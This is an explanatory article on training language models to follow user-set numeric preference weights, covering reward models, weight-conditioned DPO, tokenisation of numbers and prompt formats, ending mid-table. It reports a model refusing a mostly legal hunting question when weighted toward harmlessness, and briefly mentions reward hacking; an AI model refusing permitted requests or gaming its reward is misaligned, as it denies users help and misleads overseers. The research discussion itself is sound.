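# Giving a language model numeric preference weights: why direct input fails and what is done instead

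## What the weights are for and what the policy must do with them

Suppose two people ask a language model which animals they can hunt for fun. One is a licensed hunter who wants a full list. The other is a teacher setting up the model for a classroom, who would rather it refused or at least attached a warning. To serve both, a developer can train the model to adjust its answers to numeric weights that each user sets, such as 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness for the hunter and the reverse for the teacher. Researchers call this multi-objective alignment.

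Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put this question to a model they had trained to respond to such numbers. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk, moose and bear and recommended hunting as a way to spend time outdoors. With the weight split evenly, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. A flat refusal can score well on harmlessness even though it is a poor reply to a question about a mostly legal pastime. The weights steer the model towards scores that only approximate the qualities people care about.

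### Scores, weights and the Pareto front

An objective is one quality on which a developer scores the output, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity. The scores come from reward models, each of which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for one objective. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, so that it gives that response the higher score. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for one pair as −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse responses, r is the score, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better response's score rises relative to the worse one's.

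The weight vector, w, holds one non-negative number per objective, and the numbers sum to 1. The weighted reward of a response is the sum of its scores on the objectives, each multiplied by that objective's weight. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) imposes these constraints on the weights so that people can read them as percentages and so that the weighted reward stays on the same scale.

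Suppose response A scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, while response B scores 0.5 and 0.8. For a user who weights helpfulness at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2, A's weighted score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 and B's is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, so A is better. If the weights are swapped, A's score is 0.42 and B's is 0.74, so B is better. The two responses tie at about 0.63 when the helpfulness weight is 5/9, or about 0.56.

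All of this assumes the scores are on comparable scales. If harmlessness were scored out of 10, A would score 3 and B would score 8, and B would have the higher weighted total even for the user who put 80% on helpfulness (2.0 against 1.32). Gupta and colleagues rescale every reward to roughly the range 0 to 1.

One response dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of options that nothing else dominates, so moving along it always lowers the score on at least one objective. A response C with scores of 0.4 and 0.7 is off the front because B is better on both objectives, so no weights would select it. Neither A nor B dominates a response D with scores of 0.65 and 0.5, but D is never selected either, because A or B has a higher weighted sum whatever the weights. *One Model for All*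 (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known limits of a weighted sum, which often misses the parts of a front that bend inwards.

Whole models can be compared in the same way, using average scores instead of single ones. In this literature a language model is a policy, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A weight-conditioned policy gives a distribution that also depends on the weights, written π(y | x, w). *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, states that the defining feature is that every weighting shares the same parameters (the learned numbers inside the network) and only the input w changes.

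### The training goal

Formally, the developer looks for parameters θ that achieve

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w)}\Big[\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,w)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy produces a response y to a prompt x under weights w, the reward models score the response, and the weights combine the scores. The goal averages the combined score over responses, over prompts from a data set D, and over weight vectors drawn from a distribution p. How to choose p is itself a research question. The last term subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model, π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Many Preferences, Few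 Policies* (2026) gives the same goal for one fixed w and allows other measures of drift. Lee and colleagues describe the average over sampled weights as the standard choice for a single conditioned model.

The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. A policy trained to maximize scores without it tends to produce poor responses that still score well, a failure known as reward hacking. Gupta and colleagues report that a β of 0.01 prevented significant reward hacking in their experiments.

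The penalty also determines how sharply the policy reacts to the weights. Without it, the best policy in the A/B example gives A every time the helpfulness weight exceeds 5/9 and B every time it falls short, which is a switch where the user may have expected a dial. With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(weighted reward / β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the original model gave A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the results are these:

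| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Weighted reward of A | Weighted reward of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.78 | 0.56 | 90% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 38% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 4% |

He and colleagues demonstrate the switch in a toy task. A simulated fisherman has 200 steps, and on each he either fishes or gathers wood, succeeding half the time. However he divides his time, his fish and wood add up to about 100. With a weight of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish, gathering only wood earns 0.6 × 100 = 60, while a 60/40 split earns 36 + 16 = 52, so the best policy never fishes. When He and colleagues trained policies on weighted sums at nine settings, one objective tended to dominate. Their method adds a second penalty that grows as the average rewards move away from the weights. This makes 60% a share of the outcome, whereas in the plain weighted sum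 it is a rate of exchange between objectives. The weighted sum remains the usual reference point in work on language models, and a user who types 60% may well not know which meaning applies.

Another weakness is the averaging over w, which makes a good average reward weak evidence that a user's numbers have any effect. If the training weights are spread evenly between the two extremes, a policy that always gives B earns 0.65 on average before any penalty, while a policy that follows the weights perfectly earns 0.74. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a policy that ignores the weights as its uncontrollable baseline. The weights vary during its training but never enter the network.

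### The training methods

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a learned vector, called its token embedding, and the model's first layer operates on these vectors. The model writes a response one token at a time, each time producing probabilities for the next token.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on example responses by raising the probability of each successive token in them. Reinforcement learning from reward models uses the model's own responses instead. The reward models score these responses, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

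Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reinforcement-learning step. It takes a pair of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measuring both against the original model. Gupta and colleagues adapt it to several objectives. They sample a weight vector, have the current model write two responses under it, and use the weighted reward to choose the preferred one. If the two responses were A and B, the pair would train the model towards A under weights (0.8, 0.2) and towards B under (0.2, 0.8). The reward models receive only the original prompt, without the weights, so a response's scores do not depend on the weights the user asked for.

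LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the memory needed to train a model with any of these methods. It freezes each large parameter matrix it applies to and trains two small matrices whose product is added to the frozen one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the two small matrices at rank 64 together contain about 3% as many numbers as the original. With LoRA at that rank, He and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card.

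### The cost of one model per weighting

One way to serve many users is to train a separate model for each weight vector w. Each run then optimizes a single reward, and the model never needs the weights as input, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of one tenth, there are 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Gupta and colleagues call the approach infeasible in practice because preferences differ between users and change over time.

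Lee and colleagues measured training time for two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, on a seven-billion-parameter model. Eleven separate runs took 101.94 GPU hours, or a little over nine hours each. Their single weight-conditioned model covered the whole range of weights and took 8.95 GPU hours to train, about as long as one separate run. At the rate of the separate runs, the 66 settings for three objectives would take some 600 GPU hours, and the developer would then have to store and serve 66 models.

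A single shared model may perform worse than separate specialists. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) acknowledges that conditioned policies are more flexible and need fewer resources, but cites earlier observations that they do worse than specialists at any given weighting. In principle, the shared policy cannot beat a specialist of the same size at the specialist's own weighting, because the specialist could do whatever the shared policy does there. Lee and colleagues nevertheless found that their conditioned model matched or beat the eleven specialists, presumably because the specialists' training fell short of the ideal. The result comes from the method's own developers and rests on reward-model scores, so it does not settle the matter, but it suggests that the loss from sharing need not be large. A developer could accept some loss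 anyway, since the alternative is to train eleven or more specialists.

### How small networks take the weights

Reinforcement-learning researchers built weight-conditioned policies before anyone tried to do so with language models. Their networks are small, and the input is typically a list of numbers describing the state of a game or a machine. To condition the network on w, the designer appends the weights to this list. If the state has ten numbers and there are two objectives, the network takes twelve inputs. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix, so the matrix gains two columns, which are trained with the rest of the network. A small change in a preference weight then makes a small change in the first layer's output.

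Abels, Roijers and colleagues built an early network of this type in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their test game, a cart digs up two kinds of ore and burns fuel, and the weights represent the day's prices. The network's first layers reduce the game's image to a list of features. Later layers combine these features with the weights to estimate how much reward of each kind an action will bring. A network trained only on current prices may lose what it learned under earlier ones, so they trained on each stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with a randomly chosen earlier set. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), a survey, describes the result as many policies inside one regression model.

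The fishing task from He and colleagues is close to the simplest use of the technique. The state is a single number, and the network's input is that number followed by the weight on wood, for example 0.1.

In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a humanoid robot, training one policy to get it back on its feet after a fall while trading energy use against resistance to being knocked about. During training, they drew vectors of preference weights at random and appended them to the robot's sensor readings. With all the weight on saving energy, the policy used 463 joules on average and succeeded 62% of the time; with all the weight on resistance, it used 666 joules and succeeded 97% of the time. Li and colleagues warn that appending the weights is often not enough for humanoid control, where the path from weights to joint movements is complicated, so they also added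 five expert sub-networks and blended their outputs in proportions that depend on the preference weights.

In all these systems, the network already took numerical features as input, and its designers trained it with the preference weights included. A pretrained language model takes a sequence of tokens and has no separate input for w. In one paper, He and colleagues append the weight to the state for the fisherman but write the weights into the prompt as text for the seven-billion-parameter language model.

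## Why the numbers cannot simply be added to the input

The fisherman's network first multiplies a list of two numbers by a matrix, and one of those numbers can be a preference weight. A language model also multiplies numbers by matrices, but only after two other steps, neither of which has an input for a weight.

### From text to the first layer

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small and later models process input in much the same way. If a user types "Which animals can I hunt for fun?", a program called a tokeniser splits the text into eight tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. It then replaces each token with its number in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the prompt becomes a list of eight whole numbers.

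GPT-2 uses the entry numbers only to look up rows in its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry and 768 columns. It copies the eight matching rows and adds a vector to each to mark its place in the prompt. The resulting array goes into the first layer of a transformer, the type of network used in almost all current language models. Each layer mixes information between the rows, transforms each row and outputs an array of the same shape. After the last layer, the model converts the final row into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

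| Stage | Contents | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser output | Entry numbers from 0 to 50,256 | 8 |
| Embedding lookup | One row of real numbers per token | 8 × 768 |
| First layer's input | The same rows with position vectors added | 8 × 768 |
| First layer's output | Transformed rows | 8 × 768 |
| Model's output | Probabilities for the next token | 50,257 |

The weight vector w = (0.7, 0.3) is a list of two real numbers. Feeding it in directly could mean placing it among the entry numbers, joining it to the array of embeddings, or typing it as text, and each method presents a different difficulty.

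### A weight as an entry number

Entry numbers are whole, so there is no entry 0.7 to look up. In GPT-2, entry 0 is the exclamation mark and entry 1 is the double quotation mark, so rounding either (0.7, 0.3) or (0.9, 0.1) to (1, 0) would give the model a quotation mark followed by an exclamation mark. Blending the two rows in proportion to the weights would produce a vector of the right length, but it would be a mixture of two punctuation marks, and tokens with neighbouring entry numbers need not have anything in common.

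A developer could instead add one new token to the vocabulary for each setting, such as eleven tokens for 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and train their embeddings. This works for those settings, but nothing makes the embedding for 0.7 start out close to the one for 0.6, and a user who wants 0.65 has no token for it. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, raise the same objection to ordinary number tokens, asking how often the token 153 would have to appear in pretraining before a model could tell how it differs from 154.

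### The raw weights among the embeddings

The array of embeddings already holds real numbers, so it can hold a value of 0.7. However, w has the wrong shape, because it has two numbers and each row of the array has 768.

Padding w with 766 zeros and attaching it as a ninth row makes the multiplication possible, but nothing in the model's training gives the new row a meaning. The first layer multiplies 0.7 by the first row of each of its matrices and 0.3 by the second. Pretraining set those matrix rows to suit the first two coordinates of token embeddings, which have no particular connection with helpfulness or harmlessness.

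The other option is to copy what designers of small networks do and append the two weights to every row, which makes the array 8 × 770. Now the multiplication fails, because the first layer's matrices have 768 rows. The developer has to add two rows to each. If x is a token's vector, A is an original matrix and B holds the two new rows, then

$$[x,\; w]\begin{bmatrix} A \\ B \end{bmatrix} = xA + wB$$

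If B starts as zeros, the model behaves as it did before, whatever the weights, and if B starts as random numbers, the weights disturb the output randomly. Only training can give B values that turn a change in the weights into a useful change in the response. The wider array is also unnecessary because, as the equation shows, appending w has the same effect as multiplying it by a small learned matrix and adding the result, an operation usually called a learned projection.

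### The claim that concatenation is infeasible

The best-known statement of this difficulty is in *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training one model for many weightings. It describes concatenating w to the input as "generally infeasible" in language-model alignment. The paper argues that because a language model's transformer takes tokenised prompts, and tokenisation makes no provision for a vector of real numbers, appending one directly may stop the model from producing meaningful responses.

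They argued this but did not report any test in which they added the raw weights to a language model's input. Their language-model experiments, on GPT-2 and Alpaca-7B, compared their method with training a separate model for each weighting and with averaging the parameters of specialist models. An appendix compares it with a third method on GPT-2. *HyperDPO* (2024), an earlier preprint of the same work, introduces the same solution for language models but does not claim that adding the weights to the input would fail.

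The missing experiment matters because direct input could fail in different ways. A model that has not been fine-tuned might produce gibberish when given a padded row, or it might answer normally, with the weights having no effect. A fairer trial would attach the padded row and then fine-tune the model so that its layers could adapt, and this could well work. The argument from Ren and colleagues is sound for a model that has had no training with w in its input, but "infeasible" is too strong for other cases.

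### A transformer that did take the weights

Concatenation succeeded in one experiment in the same paper. The task was to rank web pages for a search query, using a public Microsoft dataset of 10,000 queries. The dataset lists pages for each query and describes each page by 131 numerical features. Ren and colleagues first trained a base model to rank pages by relevance. They then wanted a model that would also serve five other objectives (two click counts, the time visitors spent on a page, and two quality scores) in whatever proportions the user chose.

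The conditioned model was a transformer with two layers and a hidden size of 64, so it represented each page internally as 64 numbers. Its first layer received the five weights concatenated to the 131 numbers describing each page, for a total of 136. It was trained with randomly drawn weight vectors.

| Method | Hypervolume | Relevance score | Training time (seconds) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
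| One model, weights concatenated | 2.039 × 10⁻³ | 0.432 | 4,043 | 50,432 |
| Separate training for each of 11 weightings | 1.648 × 10⁻³ | 0.355 | 14,649 | 551,232 |
| Averaged parameters of specialists | 1.468 × 10⁻³ | 0.382 | 6,062 | 250,615 |

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible scores a method's results dominate, so higher is better. The concatenated model's hypervolume is 24% higher than that of separate training, and the model also kept more of the original relevance. However, the method's own developers reported these results, and eleven points are a small sample of a front with five objectives. Part of the gap presumably reflects how well each method happened to train. Still, the weights clearly reached the network and had a useful effect there.

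Conditioning the model added few parameters. Each of the eleven separate models has 50,112 parameters, and the conditioned model has 320 more, which is the size of the matrix B in the equation above (five weights times 64 hidden units).

Like the small networks for games and robots, the ranking model already took numerical features, and Ren and colleagues trained it from scratch with the preference weights among its inputs. They also tried freezing a pretrained ranker that did not take the preference weights, training a second network that did, and adding its output to the ranker's score. In tests with two objectives, this did slightly better overall than training from scratch at the same depth.

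The obstacles are the token interface, which accepts only entries from a vocabulary, and the pretraining, which did not train the layers to use a weight vector, rather than the transformer architecture itself.

### What a trained projection changes

A developer can avoid both problems by skipping the vocabulary lookup and training a component that converts w into a form the layers can use. For GPT-2 and two objectives, the simplest version is a matrix with two rows, p₁ and p₂, of 768 numbers each. Multiplying w by this matrix gives 0.7p₁ + 0.3p₂, a vector of the right width to join the prompt as a ninth row. Training adjusts p₁ and p₂, and possibly the layers too, until the responses follow the preference weights. The matrix adds 1,536 parameters to a model that has over a hundred million.

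Because the weights sum to 1, every setting lies on the straight line between p₁ and p₂. The vector for 0.65 is therefore halfway between those for 0.6 and 0.7, even if 0.65 never appeared in training. The input changes smoothly with the weights, but later layers can still respond unevenly.

Many models that accept images use the same approach, with a trained component that turns pieces of a picture into vectors as wide as the token embeddings. Hyper Prompt Tuning, which Ren and colleagues adopted for language models, is a more elaborate version. Small networks use w to adjust a block of learned vectors placed before the prompt.

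Dutulescu and colleagues applied the idea to numbers in general. They insert a marker before each number in the text and use a learned function to compute the marker's embedding from the number's value. They considered passing the bare value through a small network but described that design as "unstable for large magnitudes and insensitive to fine-grained fractional differences", and tested functions that take in the number's digits instead. Instability at large magnitudes hardly matters for weights, which never exceed 1. Insensitivity to small differences would matter to a user choosing between 0.65 and 0.70, but Dutulescu and colleagues give no measurements of the bare-value design.

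With the better of these, the share of exactly correct answers on a set of numerical tasks rose from 68.7% to 72.4%. Division improved most, from 46% to 65%, while accuracy at finding remainders fell slightly from a very low level. The model was the size of GPT-2 and was trained from scratch on these tasks alone. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can use a number supplied as a computed embedding, but not how readily a large pretrained model would learn to do so.

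Researchers who work on weight-conditioned policies treat the extra input as an ordinary design option. Lee and colleagues say they wrote the weights into the prompt as text for simplicity. They mention a separate embedding or auxiliary input as the alternative.

### How tokenisers split a typed weight

Typed digits need no new components, because the tokeniser and embedding matrix already cover them, and they were common in the model's pretraining data. But the first layer receives only a sequence of vectors for symbols. The input format does not encode that 0.7 is a quantity, that it is more than 0.65, or by how much, so the model must have learned this from text.

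How hard that is depends partly on how the tokeniser splits the number. Most tokenisers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new vocabulary entry. Strings therefore become tokens because they are frequent in the training text, regardless of place value. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that 9.11 often becomes the tokens 9, "." and 11, while 9.9 becomes 9, "." and 9. The split can also vary with the surrounding text.

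Many developers now add a rule for digits, and Dutulescu and colleagues describe two common choices. The Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. The two schemes would typically split a typed weight like this:

| Typed weight | One token per digit | Tokens of up to three digits |
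|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 · . · 7 | 0 · . · 7 |
| 0.70 | 0 · . · 7 · 0 | 0 · . · 70 |
| 0.65 | 0 · . · 6 · 5 | 0 · . · 65 |
| 70% | 7 · 0 · % | 70 · % |

With one token per digit, the first digit after the decimal point always stands for tenths, and 0.70 is 0.7 with a zero on the end. With longer tokens, 0.7 and 0.70 are the same weight but end in different tokens with separately learned embeddings. Worse, 0.65 ends in a token for sixty-five and 0.7 in a token for seven, so the smaller weight ends in the larger number. A developer can avoid this by always using the same number of decimal places. Whole percentages also work, except for weights below 10%, and Lee and colleagues use them.

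Developers cannot always check which scheme a model uses. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) groups open models by the largest whole number that has its own token, but does not categorise closed models whose tokenisers are not publicly documented.

Splitting a number into several tokens also adds computation. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) found that leading models need excessive numbers of reasoning tokens for basic calculations, and that this splitting makes the problem worse. They propose an encoding that fits any number into one token, and report that small models using it learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. The inefficiency matters less for preference weights, because the weighted sum is calculated as part of the reward during training, not by the policy.

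Typed weights also share the prompt with any numbers in the user's question. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which irrelevant numerical information lowered some models' accuracy on mathematical problems by up to 65%. A weight such as "70% helpful" would be irrelevant in this way when a user asks for help with algebra. Newer models are probably harder to distract, and training with weights in the prompt should teach a model to keep them separate from the question, but this is worth checking.

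### How well models represent and compare numbers

Language models receive a number's digits as separate symbols, but they still represent its approximate size internally. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested for this in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, using seven open-weight models with seven to eight billion parameters. At each layer, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict a number's logarithm from the row of the array that corresponds to its last token. At Mistral-7B's best layer, the probe recovered numbers with a median error of about 2.3% in artificial test sentences and 19% in scientific papers.

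Accurate estimates of the value became possible only after several layers, whereas a learned projection supplies the value at the first layer. The estimates also depended on notation. When Yuchi and colleagues fitted a probe to both ordinary and scientific notation, it explained more than 99.8% of the variation in the artificial data. A probe fitted to one notation and tested on the other explained only 56% or 34%.

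The estimates were also too coarse to separate close values. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, as the weights 0.65 and 0.70 do, comparing their estimated sizes gave the right order no more often than chance. Yuchi and colleagues also trained a second kind of probe to identify the larger of two numbers. It did much better with close values in four of the seven models, so at least some of the models contained finer information. None of the numbers in the artificial sentences was below 10, so any conclusion about preference weights is an extrapolation.

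A language model can encode which of two numbers is larger without using that information in its answer. Yuchi and colleagues asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Probes on the models' internal states gave the right answer 93% to 99% of the time, but the models' written answers were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, apparently because the answer to the worked example in the prompt was also the second number. When they swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B switched to always choosing the first. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 94%, so size helps. But experiments in this literature often use smaller models, including the seven-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues trained.

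Weights in a prompt will normally share one notation, and Yuchi and colleagues mention in a footnote that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. However, *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigates why one of their seven models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, calls 9.11 bigger than 9.8. The paper hypothesizes that the error depends on the format of the prompt, and its tests include the same question with and without a "Q:" in front.

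The two findings are compatible. Random pairs of numbers with two to nine digits seldom have the same whole part and decimals of different lengths, so a model can compare them perfectly and still make the 9.11 error. The weights 0.65 and 0.7 have the same form as the numbers in that error.

A weight-conditioned policy needs more than the correct order of weights. Its responses should also barely change when a user moves a weight from 0.69 to 0.70. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports experiments in which language models rated the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The ratings reflected both numerical distance and edit distance, the number of characters one must change to turn one string into another. By edit distance, 0.70 is closer to 0.10 (one character) than to 0.69 (two characters). If a policy inherited some of this tendency,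 its responses could change abruptly when the user expects a small change. The experiments covered only whole numbers and the models' stated ratings, so this effect on a policy is a conjecture, but a developer can test it by moving the weight in small steps.

Fine-tuning closes much of the gap between representing a number and using it. Yuchi and colleagues raised the seven models' average accuracy from 57% to 92% by training them with LoRA on 8,000 mixed-notation comparisons. Also rewarding the models during training for internal states that made the comparison easy to read off raised the average to 95%. A policy trained with weights in its prompt gets similar practice, and its task is in one respect easier because it only has to shift its responses steadily as the digits change, without stating which number is larger.

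## Writing the weights into the prompt as text

The simplest workaround is to write the weights into the prompt as text, which needs no new components. The developer only has to decide what text to use and how to train the model to respond to the numbers.

### Four formats

In MO-ODPO (multi-objective online DPO), Gupta and colleagues place a short system instruction before the user's prompt. The instruction lists the weights as named decimals on one line, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2", between a line marking its beginning and another marking its end.

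In MAESTRO, a method by Lee and colleagues, the input opens with the weights written as percentages, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Next comes a fixed passage that describes each objective and instructs the model to follow the weights, and then the user's prompt. Because the passage is the same at every setting, it can define "harmless" but cannot convey how much harmlessness the user wants.

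*Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents Directional Preference Alignment, which writes the weights as a formula. The prompt instructs the model to maximize a weighted rating such as helpfulness × 0.8 − verbosity × 0.6, where the minus sign means the user wants shorter responses. The squares of the two weights sum to 1 (0.64 + 0.36), whereas in an ordinary weight vector the weights themselves do. On a chart with helpfulness on one axis and verbosity on the other, the weights therefore form an arrow of length 1, and the best response is the one farthest in the arrow's direction.

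The two notations are easy to convert. If brevity is the negative of verbosity, dividing 0.8 and 0.6 by their sum gives weights of about 0.57 on helpfulness and 0.43 on brevity, without changing which response scores higher. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained on vectors from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), which in ordinary weights is a range from all helpfulness to an even split between helpfulness and brevity. They saw no need for positive weights on verbosity, because training for helpfulness already tends to lengthen responses.

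*MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) uses tags in angle brackets, each holding an objective's name and a whole-number level, such as "helpfulness 5". Helpfulness and honesty have up to five levels, and harmlessness has two. A prompt can include tags for one, two or all three objectives.

| Source | Text for a user who mainly wants helpfulness | What the numbers are |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2 | Shares that sum to 1 |
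| Lee and colleagues | Be 80% helpful, 20% harmless. | Shares that sum to 100% |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | helpfulness × 0.8 − verbosity × 0.6 | A direction, with negative values allowed |
| Zhang and colleagues | helpfulness 5, harmless 1 | A separate level for each objective |

Levels differ from weights in that a user can ask for the top level of everything. They also differ in training. Zhang and colleagues use a classifier to estimate how likely a response is to belong at each level, and their reward appears to depend on the estimate for the level in the tag. A model asked for level 2 would then get a higher reward for a level-2 response than for an excellent one, so a level is closer to a target score than to a weight.

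The tags had an effect. When Zhang and colleagues raised a single tag from 1 to 5, the average helpfulness score rose from 2.5 to 3.8, and the honesty score rose almost as much. Moving the harmlessness tag to its higher level raised that score only from 0.72 to 0.77. Responses to a prompt with both the helpfulness and harmlessness tags at their top levels scored 0.87 on harmlessness, so adding a second tag seems to have affected the score more than raising the harmlessness level did.

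The training signal behind these results was noisy. With five levels each for helpfulness and honesty, the seven-billion-parameter classifier matched the labelled levels only 29% of the time, and one ten times larger matched them 38% of the time. Such a signal can still push scores in the right direction when averaged over many examples, but it gives little reason to expect level 3 to differ reliably from level 4.

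### One training step of MO-ODPO

MO-ODPO repeats the following steps for each prompt in the training set:

1. Draw a weight vector from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over weight vectors whose parameter alpha decides whether the draws favour even splits or extremes.
2. Round each weight to one decimal place, so that (0.783, 0.217) becomes (0.8, 0.2).
3. Write the rounded weights into the prefix and put it in front of the prompt.
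4. Have the current policy write two responses to the combined text.
5. Give each response to every reward model, along with the original prompt but without the prefix.
6. Multiply each response's scores by the rounded weights and add them up.
7. Label the response with the higher total as the preferred one.
8. Update the policy with the DPO loss, with the prefix in place.

If x′ is the prompt with its prefix, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, and π₀ is the original model, the loss in the last step is

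$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x')}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x')} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x')}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x')}\right)$$

Each fraction measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is about 0.693. With the β of 0.01 that Gupta and colleagues used, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the other lowers the loss only to about 0.686. Much larger changes would therefore continue to lower the loss, and the original model only weakly constrains training.

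Gupta and colleagues found no change in their results when they computed the original model's probabilities from the plain prompt instead of x′. The check matters because the original model has no training with the prefix, so its probabilities for x′ might be unreliable.

### How the labels give the digits a meaning

The reward models do not receive the prefix, so the weights affect only the sum in step 6 and the label that depends on it. Zhang and colleagues also remove their tags before scoring, because their reward model was trained on prompts without tags.

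In the earlier example, response A beats response B under the prefix (0.8, 0.2) and loses to it under (0.2, 0.8). The two training examples differ only in their digits, so the policy can reduce its loss on both only if the digits change the probabilities it gives to the two responses. No step in the procedure defines 0.8 as a large share, so the model has to learn what the digits mean from which response wins when they appear.

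In many pairs, one response is better on both objectives. It wins under every weighting, so the model learns to write better responses in general but learns nothing about the digits. The model learns about the digits from pairs in which each response is better on one objective. Each of these pairs has its own weight at which the preferred response switches, such as the 5/9 in the earlier example. As the helpfulness weight rises, the more helpful response wins in a growing share of these pairs, so training pushes the policy to shift gradually over the whole range, even though each label is all or nothing.

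The labels also discard the margin of each win. A win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.5, even though a gap of 0.001 may just be error in the reward models. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using the size of the score, but this makes training more sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

The model seems to improve in general quality before it learns to follow the preference weights. After one pass through the summarization data, the MO-ODPO policy had higher rewards than a rival method trained on target scores, but its results differed little from one weighting to another. Further passes widened the differences considerably. This may be because pairs with a clear overall winner push the policy the same way under every prefix from the start. A developer who stops training when the average reward levels off could end up with a good model that barely responds to the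 preference weights.

### What rounding to tenths allows

Rounding turns a continuous range into a finite list. Choosing weights in tenths amounts to dividing ten equal pieces among K objectives, which can be done in

$$\binom{10 + K - 1}{K - 1}$$

ways. That gives the 11 settings for two objectives and 66 for three mentioned earlier, and 1,001 for five. With whole percentages, the totals are 101, 5,151 and about 4.6 million.

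When there are fewer possible settings, the model trains on more examples of each. In a training run of 100,000 examples, each of the 11 settings for two objectives appears about 9,000 times on average, and each of the 1,001 settings for five objectives appears about 100 times. If the weights for five objectives were whole percentages, almost every setting would be missing from the run. The model would have to infer its response from similar settings, which is possible because they share digits and field names.

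When the weights are drawn uniformly, as in the dialogue experiment from Gupta and colleagues, the two extreme settings each get about 5% of the examples and the other nine get about 10% each. This is because any helpfulness weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, but only weights below 0.05 round to 0. With three or more objectives, the rounded weights may also not add up to 1. For example, (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) becomes three weights of 0.3, and the developer has to decide how to assign the missing 0.1.

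A step of 0.1 is also fairly large. In the earlier example with responses A and B, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the ideal probability of A from 38% to 60%. A user who wants something in between can type 0.55, since the tokeniser accepts it, but the policy was not trained at that setting.

### Results on dialogue and summaries

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on two tasks with two objectives each. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, one reward model scored the quality of a summary and tended to score comprehensive ones higher, while the other scored whether the post supported the summary's claims and tended to score short ones higher. The policies were two small versions of Google's PaLM 2, XS and XXS, and the reward models were also XS.

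They compared MO-ODPO with four alternatives at 11 weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with roughly equal computing budgets:

| Method | How the weights take effect | Result against MO-ODPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Average the parameters of specialists trained by reinforcement learning | Dominated |
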